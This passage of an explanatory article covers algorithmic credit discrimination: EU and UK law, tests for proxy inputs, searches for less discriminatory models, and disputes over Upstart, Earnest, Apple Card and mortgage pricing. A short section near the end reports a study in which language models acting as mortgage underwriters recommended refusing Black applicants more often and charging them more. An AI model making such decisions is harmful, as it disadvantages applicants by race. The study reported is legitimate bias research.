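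EU directives ban indirect discrimination by race, ethnic origin or sex in services available to the public, including credit. The directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment. Some countries go further, including Germany, whose equality law also covers these traits in standard mass-market contracts. Loans often don't qualify, though, because lenders assess each borrower individually. German law protects race and ethnic origin more broadly, so an ethnic minority customer of the German furniture shop would have had a clearer claim than an older customer.

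A revised EU directive on consumer credit, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, extends the list. It forbids lenders from discriminating in the conditions for getting a loan, on any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, disability, religion, language and property. Lenders may still set different conditions if objective criteria justify them; otherwise they couldn't consider a borrower's finances. The directive doesn't spell out how this applies to neutral inputs. It also exempts some short, interest-free payment periods offered by sellers, so it probably doesn't cover the German shop's 14-day invoices.

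The EU's top court has taken a broad view of who can bring a discrimination claim. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters in a mostly Roma district about six metres up, too high for customers to read. The court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect the claimant, a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma, because she suffered from the same practice as her Roma neighbours. A customer from the ethnic majority who was refused credit because of an Android phone might make a similar argument.

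In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination by lenders on the basis of race, sex, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation and gender reassignment. Its rules on services don't cover marriage. They cover age in principle, but financial services have a broad exemption from the age rules, so a lender that required a smartphone would face less legal risk from older applicants than from disabled ones.

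British claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants were less likely to pass a test required for promotion, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they could still bring a claim. A claimant could likewise show that a lender's phone variable disadvantages Black applicants without explaining why fewer of them own iPhones.

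## Testing a variable and searching for a fairer model

Before using a device variable, a lender can check whether it helps predict repayment or mostly stands in for a protected trait. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about such checks. A review usually starts with the list of inputs. A former regulator said lenders often sort them into red (banned), yellow (needs more analysis) and green (clearly related to credit). Lenders also measure how closely each input correlates with race or another protected trait.

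A correlation with race shows that an input could create a gap, but not whether the lender has a good reason to use it. In the two-group phone example, 70% of group A and 40% of group B own the phone. That correlation would be the same whether owners repaid much more often than non-owners in their own group or no more often. To tell these cases apart, the lender has to compare repayment between owners and non-owners within each group.

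### Scoring everyone as an average member

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that does this in two steps:

1. Fit the model with group membership (G) included. The phone's weight then reflects only differences between people in the same group.
2. When scoring applicants, replace each person's own G with the population average, so that everyone gets the same value.

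If half the population belongs to group B, the formula for the score is:

score = a + bX + c × 0.5

The table applies this to the two-group example and to a variation in which the phone does predict repayment. Both use a 6% cutoff.

| | Phone only tracks the group | Phone predicts repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Default rates in group A | 4% with or without the phone | 3% for owners, 7% for others |
| Default rates in group B | 8% with or without the phone | 3% for owners, 7% for others |
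| Approved by the ordinary model | 70% of A, 40% of B | 70% of A, 40% of B |
| Phone's weight in the ordinary model | −1.2 percentage points | −4 percentage points |
| Phone's weight once G is included | 0 | −4 percentage points |
| Approved after averaging | Same share of A and B | 70% of A, 40% of B |

In the column where the phone only tracks the group, its weight falls to zero and everyone's score becomes 6%. The AUC drops from about 53% to 50% because all of the phone's predictive power came from group membership. Nothing changes in the other column, and the 30-point approval gap remains.

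Banning the phone as an input would treat the two cases alike and deprive the lender of a real predictor in the second. That is why Pope and Sydnor say their method keeps more accuracy than a ban. They tested it on data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US system that predicts which unemployed people are likely to run out of benefits. IZA World of Labor (2021) describes the same averaging step and notes that it still loses some predictive power compared with using the protected trait openly.

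The method doesn't remove gaps that come from income. In the earlier example where phone ownership tracks income, including G only reduces the difference between owners' and non-owners' scores from 3.0 to about 2.8 points. The lender still approves 65% of A and 50% of B.

It also needs good data on group membership. Suppose the lender estimates membership from names and addresses and gets a random 20% of each group wrong. In the example where phone ownership only tracks group membership, ownership then keeps about two-thirds of its misleading weight. Owners score 5.6% and non-owners 6.4%, so the lender approves 70% of A and 40% of B, the same as if it had done nothing.

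Overlapping inputs cause another problem. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) considers an audit that compares how much a model uses an input with and without the protected trait. If two inputs carry the same information, a regression may put all the weight on either one. A phone's operating system could therefore get a weight of zero merely because the model relies on the manufacturer instead.

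### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, start from employment law and ask whether an input penalises people who are just as qualified as everyone else. Their "input accountability test" works roughly like this:

1. Choose the quality that the lender may legitimately look for, such as the ability to repay, and find a measure of it.
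2. Use that measure to predict who has the input, in this case the phone.
3. Check whether the prediction errors are correlated with the protected trait. If they are, the input fails.

Suppose the lender's measure is income, and in both groups 80% of high earners and 30% of everyone else own the phone. Income then explains the whole ownership gap between the groups, and the phone passes the test. If only 60% of high earners in group B owned it and the other rates stayed the same, the phone would fail, because high earners in B would be losing points for something unrelated to their income.

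The result depends heavily on how the test measures ability to repay. If it uses actual repayment, even the phone with default rates of 3% and 7% in both groups fails. Among people who repaid, about 71% of A and 41% of B own that phone, because many people with a 7% risk of default repay anyway. The test requires each person's underlying ability to repay, and a lender that could observe that wouldn't need to know which phone they own.

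Phone ownership can also pass the test even if it works badly for one group. In the earlier example of an unreliable input, safe members of B own the phone less often than safe members of A, but risky members of B own it more often. These differences cancel out, so the errors have no overall correlation with group membership. Yet the lender refuses B's safe borrowers four times as often as A's. A more careful version of the test would check safe and risky borrowers separately.

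### Judging the inputs or the whole model

Gillis (2021) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that fair lending law's traditional focus on inputs no longer works for algorithms. Gillis uses simulations on mortgage data to argue that regulators should measure the disparities a whole model produces, for disparate treatment as well as disparate impact.

Some of the earlier examples support this view, because they involve problems that a list of approved inputs would not reveal. A decision tree can use phone type and time of day together to identify the group, even if each looks harmless alone. And if a lender removes the operating system as an input, the model may shift its weight to the manufacturer.

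The best reply is that outcomes alone can't show whether a gap is justified. Phone ownership produces approval rates of 70% and 40% in both of the table's cases, but it helps to identify safe borrowers in only one. Repayment records could even mislead a regulator. Where phone ownership predicts only group membership, approved borrowers in B default more often than those in A, which makes the lender look lenient towards B. The records don't show that the members of A it refused were as safe as those it approved.

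A lender therefore needs to test both the whole model, to measure the gap, and the individual inputs, to see which of them it could defend. A plaintiff usually needs to test the inputs too, because *Inclusive Communities* requires plaintiffs to identify the policy that caused the gap.

Some outcome tests are also too easy to pass. A lawyer at one institution told Black, Bogen and colleagues that it compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considers a model low-risk if it doesn't make the disparity worse. The model in which the phone only tracks the group would pass because it understates the difference between the groups' default rates, yet its approval rate is 30 percentage points lower for group B.

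### How to search for an alternative

If a model has a gap, the lender can look for another model that predicts about as well and has a smaller gap. It needs to divide its past applications into three sets: one for fitting models, one for choosing among them, and one for checking the chosen model. It also has to decide in advance how to measure the gap and how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

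The simplest search drops one input at a time, refits the model and records what happens to accuracy and the gap. Refitting matters because the other weights change when an input is removed. Most of the lenders in the interviews relied on this "drop-one" method, though one participant called it "an old school method" that no longer works. The method misses cases where two inputs have to be removed together. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 10 inputs have about 1,000 possible subsets and 30 have more than a billion.

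The lender can also make an input coarser. It might replace "iPhone" and "Android phone" with "phone", so that brand no longer affects the score. At the German furniture shop, this change would merge customers who defaulted at 1.80% and 2.53%, but keep the larger difference between phones and desktop computers. In the United States, it would help a group that owns fewer iPhones, but not one whose members more often have only a phone to apply on.

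A more powerful approach changes what the model tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises prediction errors, but the lender can add a penalty for disparity:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

With λ at zero, this is the ordinary model. As λ rises, the model gives up more accuracy for a smaller difference in scores. In the two-group example, with squared errors, a λ of 2.75 halves the phone's weight. Owners then score 5.7% and non-owners 6.3%, so a 6% cutoff approves the same people as before. Because a smaller difference in scores may not change who is approved, a lender that cares about approvals has to check the approval gap at its actual cutoff.

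A related technique trains a second model to guess each applicant's group from the first model's scores, and penalises the first model when the guesses are accurate. An engineer in the interviews said an adversarial method like this was far more effective than drop-one.

The last approach keeps the training method the same and produces many models, for example by changing the random starting point or resampling the data. Black, Koepke and colleagues explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that this can work because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 applicants would all repay, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and two models each wrongly refuse 20 of them. The first refuses 5 from A and 15 from B, while the second refuses 10 from each. The models are equally accurate on these applicants, but only the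 first has an approval gap.

A few of the firms interviewed train thousands of candidate models, keep those within 1% or 2% of the best performance, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. An independent monitor of the online lender Upstart also found models with smaller gaps by searching combinations of inputs, though Upstart disputed whether those models were accurate enough.

### How much accuracy a smaller gap costs

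The largest recent experiment suggests that lenders can choose a fairer model with little loss of accuracy. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) used mortgage records and two sets of American census data. For each combination of dataset and method, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5 points. The main exception was a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap might reduce accuracy by about 5%.

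A lender shouldn't expect to gain close to 20 points. That figure compares the extremes among thousands of models, and the lender's current model may already be near the middle or better. Lenders also have far more data, often hundreds of thousands of loans or more, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger samples to differ less from one another.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives a better idea of the gain from an actual search. The researchers generated 100 models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on data from other people. The Adult dataset is used to predict who earns over $50,000, and German Credit is used to predict who is creditworthy. A model's "usefulness" score rises when it selects people who qualify and falls when it selects people who don't.

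| Dataset and method | Change in selection gap (points) | Change in usefulness (points) | How often the chosen model really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Adult, random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1% |
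| German Credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.8% |
| German Credit, random forest, new random seeds | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
| German Credit, random forest, resampled data | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.3% |

The changes are relative to the average of the candidate models. On the Adult dataset, all four reductions in the gap were statistically significant, and both random forest searches also improved usefulness. On German Credit, none of the reductions was significant, and the search did little better than picking one of the 100 models at random, which would find the fairest 1% of the time. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and the tiny initial gap.

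The choice of method may matter more than the choice among similar models. Random forests had both the highest usefulness and the largest gaps in these tests. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) also found that random forests denied loans to Black applicants significantly more often than the other model types it compared.

### How close is close enough?

Lenders disagree widely about how much accuracy to give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports three common rules. An alternative may qualify if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, within the current model's margin of statistical error, or better than that of an earlier version the lender once found acceptable.

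Dropping the device variables at the German shop would have lowered the digital footprint's AUC by 1.7 points, a loss that is acceptable under a two-point rule but not under a one-point rule. Under the statistical rule, a small lender would have to accept alternatives that a large one could reject, because its margin of error is wider. For a model with an AUC of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points on 1,000 loans with 100 defaults and about 0.6 points on 100,000 loans with 10,000 defaults.

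Some lenders accept no loss of performance in exchange for a fairer model. One vendor said modellers had told them a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that the same lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. If lenders tolerate that loss when borrowers' behaviour changes, it is hard to see why they should not tolerate it to reduce a racial gap.

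The business side usually makes the final decision and can reject the fair lending team's advice. Interviewees said that regular examinations by regulators motivated their searches more than the risk of lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, their institution "wouldn't even do this review". Now that the OCC and FDIC no longer look for disparate impact, some lenders will probably search less.

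### What a search can establish

A plaintiff can almost always build a model that looks better than the lender's on past data. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that memorises who repaid in the lender's original data, then approves every later applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the original data and has no approval gap among later applicants, but no lender could use it. A complicated neural network can fit old data almost as closely without being so obviously unusable.

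Lenders normally test for this problem with data that the model hasn't seen. By the time a case reaches court, both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how it can reasonably be expected to perform on new applicants. Judges would have to consider, for instance, whether the plaintiff's model is much more complex than the lender's.

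The plaintiff's choice of data also matters. Suppose two models looked equally good during development, and the one the lender didn't pick turned out to have a smaller gap among later applicants. The lender now has a good reason to switch, but the later results are poor evidence that it did anything wrong at the time.

Laufer and colleagues show that accuracy and equal approval rates inevitably conflict only in extremely accurate models, though lenders sometimes argue that the conflict is unavoidable in general. In the two-group example, 96% of A and 92% of B would repay, so a perfect model would approve the groups at those rates. Closing the gap with the least loss of performance would mean refusing 40 of the 1,880 people who would repay. Performance, measured as the share of good borrowers approved minus the share of bad borrowers approved, would fall from 1 to 0.979. For any model below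 that level, there is, at least in theory, another that performs as well and has no gap. Real credit models score far below 0.979. One vendor in the interviews gave 0.5 as an example of a typical score on essentially the same measure.

That rival model may be impossible to build, however, because the proof assumes it can use information about whether each person will repay. A lender knows only the applicant's phone, income and credit history. If its model already makes the best possible use of those inputs, any change to its approvals will probably make it perform worse.

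Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case efficiently. Laufer and colleagues prove that a lender with full information about its applicants could still get as close to that model as it liked in a reasonable time. So the difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model isn't much of an excuse for missing a large improvement.

Hays and colleagues propose that a lender may stop searching once the expected benefit of training one more model is worth less than the cost. That benefit is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the likely improvement if it does. After 60 independently trained models, the chance that the next has the smallest measured gap is 1 in 61. In their experiments, the expected gain per extra model had by then fallen to hundredths of a percentage point. Each model cost them about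 $0.00004 to train, although a large lender's models would cost more.

Comparing many candidate models can show that a lender has searched one training method thoroughly, but not that it chose the right method or inputs. If a lender compares 10,000 models that all use the phone's operating system as an input, it still doesn't know how a model without that input would perform.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a better alternative model exists. An alternative counts as better only if it is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and an improvement on at least one of these measures. The test assumes that no such model exists unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. With little data, there rarely will be, so a small lender could pass without having a good model.

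Even an honest search will reject some models that would have turned out fairer. In the random forest tests on Adult, that happened at least 63% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for models they considered and rejected. Black, Koepke and colleagues think a rejected model might be evidence against a lender that knew the model would serve the business with a smaller gap. These positions are compatible if courts look at what the lender knew when it chose its model.

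Scholars also disagree about who should search for a fairer model. Black, Koepke and colleagues want the law to require lenders to do it, because lenders have the data and already compare many models for accuracy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* would leave the search to plaintiffs, provided they can get data for testing, which they rarely can before they sue.

### Using race to choose a model

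Every method that measures a racial gap needs data on race, or an estimate of it. Xiang (2022) calls using protected traits or proxies a technical necessity for dealing with algorithmic bias. Yet many lenders keep such data away from the people who build their models. In the interviews, one engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis showing what was wrong with it. Another institution gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can use it. A lawyer there worried that running it 150 times would be "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information".

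Critics of race-aware searches say that choosing a model for its racial results is disparate treatment. They can cite *Feeney*, where the test was whether someone adopted a policy because of its effect on a group. They can also point to the people who lose out. In the example with 100 good borrowers, switching models makes the lender refuse 10 members of A instead of 5. If the lender switched to help B, the extra five could say that it refused them because of race.

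*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is probably the critics' strongest precedent. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that to justify it the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

Defenders reply that the finished model scores every applicant by one neutral rule. Black, Koepke and colleagues distinguish this from the admissions policies that the Supreme Court struck down in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), under which race could determine whether an individual applicant was admitted. They add that the Court was applying the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which doesn't bind private companies directly. (Harvard is also private, but it accepted federal money,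 which made it subject to a statute that the Court reads the same way.) In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) challenge the view that using a protected trait in an algorithm always violates the Equal Protection Clause.

Defenders can find some support in *Ricci*. The Court said that an employer may consider race when designing a test, before anyone takes it, to give everyone a fair opportunity. A lender that compares models before launching one is in a similar position, whereas New Haven discarded results that people had already earned.

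A lender that chooses a fairer model can't defend that choice only by saying it scores everyone by one rule. A lender that deliberately chose the model with the largest racial gap could say the same, and its choice would clearly be illegal. The lender also has to argue that avoiding an unjustified gap is a legitimate purpose. This is easier to argue for mortgages, where the lender could lose a disparate-impact case under the Fair Housing Act. It is harder for credit cards now that the CFPB says ECOA creates no disparate-impact liability, except in states whose own laws create it.

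The risk also depends on how the lender uses the data. Choosing between two equally accurate models is easier to defend than training one to equalise approval rates. Black, Koepke and colleagues concede that such training may raise legal concerns. But there is no sharp line between the two, because generating 10,000 models and keeping the one with the smallest gap does slowly what the penalty λ does directly.

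Dropping a device variable is much less risky if the lender has a reason that doesn't depend on race. At the Indian lender, the iPhone variable raised the AUC by only 0.3 points. A lender with a similar result could remove the variable because it adds too little accuracy to justify collecting and maintaining the data, a reason that would apply whichever group benefited.

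## Schools, neighbourhoods and other inputs that have been challenged

The best publicly documented American lending disputes concern schools and credit histories rather than phones. As a model input, a school resembles a phone in that it isn't an explicit measure of race, lenders expect it to predict repayment, and members of different racial groups tend to attend different schools.

### The price of a Howard degree

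Upstart is an online platform that scores loan applicants for banks and investors, partly on their education. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart's website for its report *Educational Redlining* (2020). It invented applicants who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. Each was a 24-year-old analyst in New York City with a $50,000 salary and $5,000 in savings, and only the university was meant to differ. The universities included Howard, which is historically Black, and New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students.

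| Five-year loan | New York University (NYU) | New Mexico State | Howard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual percentage rate | 16.34% | 19.23% | 21.29% |
| Origination fee | $1,231 | $1,862 | $1,960 |
| Total repaid | $42,288 | $44,011 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would repay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. The fee comes out of the $30,000 loan, so the Howard graduate would also have $729 less to put towards old debts. On a three-year loan, the difference in repayments would be $583.

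These figures measure how a school affects the price, not how much more Black borrowers pay. A White Howard graduate would get the same quote as a Black one. To estimate the racial gap in price, we have to multiply the school's effect by the difference between Black and White borrowers' attendance rates, just as with phone ownership.

The same report has figures that allow a rough estimate of the disparity. At the average of the rates Wells Fargo advertised, a community college student would pay $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a student at a four-year college. About 44% of Black students, 39% of White students and 56% of Latino students attended public two-year colleges. If every student borrowed $10,000 on these terms, Black students would pay about $57 more than White students on average, and Latino students about $193 more.

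Upstart replied that the quotes came from one person who misstated his education 26 times over two and a half months, and that his credit report changed during that time. It also accused the centre of publishing the three results that suited its argument. The company said in Bloomberg's *Lender Disputes Accusations of Discrimination Based on College* that its model had also changed during the test.

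If Upstart is right, some of the $3,500 difference may not be due to Howard, because a paired test works only when everything else stays the same. The centre said its findings were consistent across its invented applicants, but it published too few loan quotes for anyone to check that claim.

Upstart's other objection was that its model scored groups of similar schools, not individual ones. According to the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a review for a group of Democratic senators, Upstart sorted schools into eight groups by their students' average admission test scores, with 999 schools in the lowest group and seven in the highest. Black and Hispanic students disproportionately attend schools with lower average scores, so the groups could still carry information about race. According to the review, Upstart never disputed that a Howard graduate would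 pay more than an NYU graduate.

Upstart also said its model approved more minority applicants than a conventional model would. The senators' reviewers objected that Upstart should have compared minority applicants with similar White applicants. Both sides could be right, since a model can approve more Black applicants than a conventional one would and still charge them more than White applicants.

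### What an independent monitor found

In December 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) and the Student Borrower Protection Center signed an agreement with Upstart that put a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, in charge of testing the model. The firm worked with two groups of statisticians and data scientists, including BLDS, one of the companies now suing the CFPB over Regulation B.

Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping schools by test scores and grouped them by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for "minority-serving institutions", which it defined as schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of these schools earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $50,000. If one minority-serving school's graduates earn $44,000 on average, 10% more than the average for such schools,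 the model treats them like graduates of a school outside this category who earn $55,000 on average.

Howard qualifies for this adjustment because about 89% of its students are Black. New Mexico State doesn't, because no group there reaches 80%. Federal law counts a college as Hispanic-serving if at least 25% of its students are Hispanic, but Upstart thought thresholds that low would include too many schools, such as many University of California campuses. A lender that copied the adjustment today would risk breaking the CFPB's ban on intentional proxies.

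Relman Colfax tested only the revised model and didn't measure the effect of these changes, so its results can't confirm or refute the Student Borrower Protection Center's findings about the earlier model.

Relman Colfax reported finding no evidence of "close proxies" for race, national origin, sex or age in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It defines these as inputs that predict repayment solely or largely because they correlate with a protected trait, which is close to Prince and Schwarcz's narrow definition. Some inputs were good at identifying people aged 62 or older, but the firm found no evidence that they predicted repayment mainly for that reason. It tested inputs one at a time, so it could have missed combinations such as "iPhone at night".

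Relman Colfax investigated any adverse impact ratio below 0.90, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. In early 2021, the model approved women and Black applicants at lower rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. It approved Hispanic, Asian and older applicants at higher rates than their comparison groups. A year later, Hispanic applicants also had a lower approval rate than their comparison group, though their ratio was still at least 0.90. The public reports leave out the exact ratios and describe only the whole model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the approval gap came from school data.

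Upstart called racial disparities in approvals an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, partly through credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

### The dispute over a fairer model

Relman Colfax then searched for a less discriminatory alternative by removing different combinations of inputs and adjusting the training settings. Its report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), describes two candidate models in detail. Upstart measured accuracy on a private scale that covers both defaults and early repayments, which reduce the interest lenders earn.

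| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lending partners' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |

To decide how much extra error was acceptable, Relman Colfax estimated how much the error of Upstart's own model would vary between similar sets of borrowers. The model's average error would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about two-thirds of the time. The firm reasoned that Upstart was already willing to accept errors in that range, so the firm considered Model 2 acceptable but not Model 4.

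Upstart compared the two models directly on the same borrowers, which can give a different answer from Relman Colfax's range. Suppose the current model's errors on five sets of borrowers are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. Upstart would reject the alternative because it is worse every time. But the current model's average error has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative is within Relman Colfax's range.

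Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, but it can't show whether the difference is large enough to matter. Relman Colfax's range, like other rules based on statistical error, is looser for small lenders than for large ones. It would make more sense to decide how much money a lender can reasonably give up for a smaller disparity between groups, then check whether the alternative model costs more than that.

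The profit figures in the table assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, so a rival model that approves people whom the current model rates as too risky will look unprofitable even if those people would repay. Upstart's partners also had no repayment records for the applicants they had refused.

Other tests suggest that Model 2 wouldn't have been much less accurate than Upstart's model. It predicted defaults about as well, so most of its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment. In a separate experiment, Relman Colfax trained an ordinary model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. The fairer one's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the firm had used data up to 2021, including those later loans, to decide which inputs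 to remove.

Upstart updated its model before this work was finished, so Relman Colfax never formally recommended Model 2. Upstart accepted nearly all of Relman Colfax's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the rule for judging accuracy, saying that lenders and investors relied on Upstart for the most accurate predictions possible. The agreement had called for alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness, and each side could claim that its rule met that requirement.

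Upstart developed its own search method, which used adversarial training, but planned to use it mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax didn't check whether the method worked. The firm did not conclude whether Upstart had broken the law, and it conceded that a court might accept Upstart's stricter rule. But it warned that if an alternative must match the current model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one.

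### School default rates at Earnest

A school's cohort default rate is the share of its former students who default on their student loans. In 2012, the CFPB warned that lenders who used it might reduce minority students' access to credit, because those students were concentrated at schools with higher rates. The FDIC took action against Sallie Mae Bank over the same input in 2014. The student lender Earnest kept it in its refinancing model until September 2017, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company's July 2025 settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office.

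The attorney general alleged that the input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. The settlement doesn't give the size of the gap. The justification it describes for the input is weak, because Earnest's staff chose the model's variables and weights based on what they thought would predict default.

The state also objected to Earnest's rule, in force until June 2023, of automatically refusing applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. It further alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. The attorney general treated inadequate precautions, including this lack of testing, as an unfair business practice in themselves. This approach gives lenders less reason to avoid testing their models. Another lender, Climb Credit, which used applicants' courses to predict their future incomes,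 told the senators that it did no disparate-impact testing.

Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation. It agreed to:

- pay $2.5 million
- stop using cohort default rates and school rankings in its models
- drop the immigration rule
- test its models every year and report to the state
- stop asking applicants for access to their social media accounts

Although Berg and colleagues' working paper had named Earnest among firms that used digital footprints, the settlement doesn't ban scoring people by their devices. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Another allegation was that Earnest's staff had to choose these from a menu that at times lacked some of the educational reasons, so they picked others. Under the same rule, a lender would have to tell an applicant if their Android phone were a main reason for a refusal, which might deter some lenders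 from using device data.

### Apple Card

The Apple Card case concerned how Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, set credit limits, not whether it scored people by the phone they owned. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs soon raised her limit to match his.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Goldman Sachs could explain its decision for everyone who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit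 records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

New York's regulator didn't publish any overall gap between men and women, and its method could have hidden one. Suppose women have shorter credit histories than men because couples tend to put loans in the husband's name. A comparison of men and women with equally long histories would then find no difference, even if women as a whole got lower limits. Relman Colfax avoided controlling for such inputs at Upstart, because even a legitimate input may have a less discriminatory alternative. New York's finding therefore shows that Goldman Sachs treated similar credit files alike, but not whether another model could have served women better.

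The same report describes a trial much closer to device scoring. For some months after the launch, Goldman Sachs offered a second chance to certain applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. If they agreed, Apple sent the bank a record of the Apple devices they had bought and the payment methods they had on file. Applicants who passed got a credit limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the trial because the data didn't make its decisions more accurate. The regulator found no violations connected with the trial.

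This is rare American evidence on device data from a real lender, though the regulator gives no figures. It doesn't show whether iPhone owners repay more often than Android owners, since the people in the trial were already Apple customers. But it does suggest that applicants with more expensive purchases aren't necessarily safer borrowers. The design also limited the harm to applicants, because the extra data could at worst leave a refusal in place.

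### Neighbourhoods and mortgage prices

The best-known estimates of unequal mortgage pricing come from *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022) by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, who also developed the input accountability test. The paper covers mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee against default. The companies charge lenders for this risk according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Because the lender doesn't bear the default risk, it can't use that risk to justify charging one borrower more than another in the same cell of the grid.

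In a 2019 version of the paper, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $250,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $200 a year. The extra interest totalled $765 million a year in that version and just over $450 million in the published one. The differences were larger in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. In the early version, online lenders discriminated about 40% less than traditional ones, but in the published version the two had similar gaps on this type of loan.

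One possible explanation is that lenders charge more where they face less competition or where borrowers are less likely to shop around. A lender could use device data in the same way, to guess who will accept a high price rather than who will default. Showing that Android users default more often wouldn't justify prices set this way.

The main criticism is that an interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can pay "discount points" upfront for a lower rate, and mortgage data from before 2018 generally don't record them. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) had data on points for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, and they also found racial gaps in interest rates, but differences in points offset these gaps. Minority and White borrowers faced the same choices but tended to choose differently, perhaps because minority borrowers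 had less cash. This casts doubt on the estimates from rates alone, although the two papers' main results come from different types of mortgages.

### Language models as underwriters

A lender could also give an application to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and ask for a decision. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* by varying the applicant's race and credit score on real mortgage applications. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical White applicants. These gaps were larger among applicants with low credit scores. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates.

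That experiment used models that are now outdated. It also gave them each applicant's race, so it tested for disparate treatment rather than the effect of a neutral input. To test a neutral input, researchers would have to leave race out and vary something correlated with it, such as the applicant's neighbourhood or phone. They can't read the weight on "Android phone" from a language model as they could from a logistic regression, but they can submit the same application with each type of phone and compare the answers. Unlike the Student Borrower Protection Center, a lender testing its own system can keep everything else fixed and repeat the comparison thousands of times.

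### How device data compares

| Input | Link to repayment | Link to group | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
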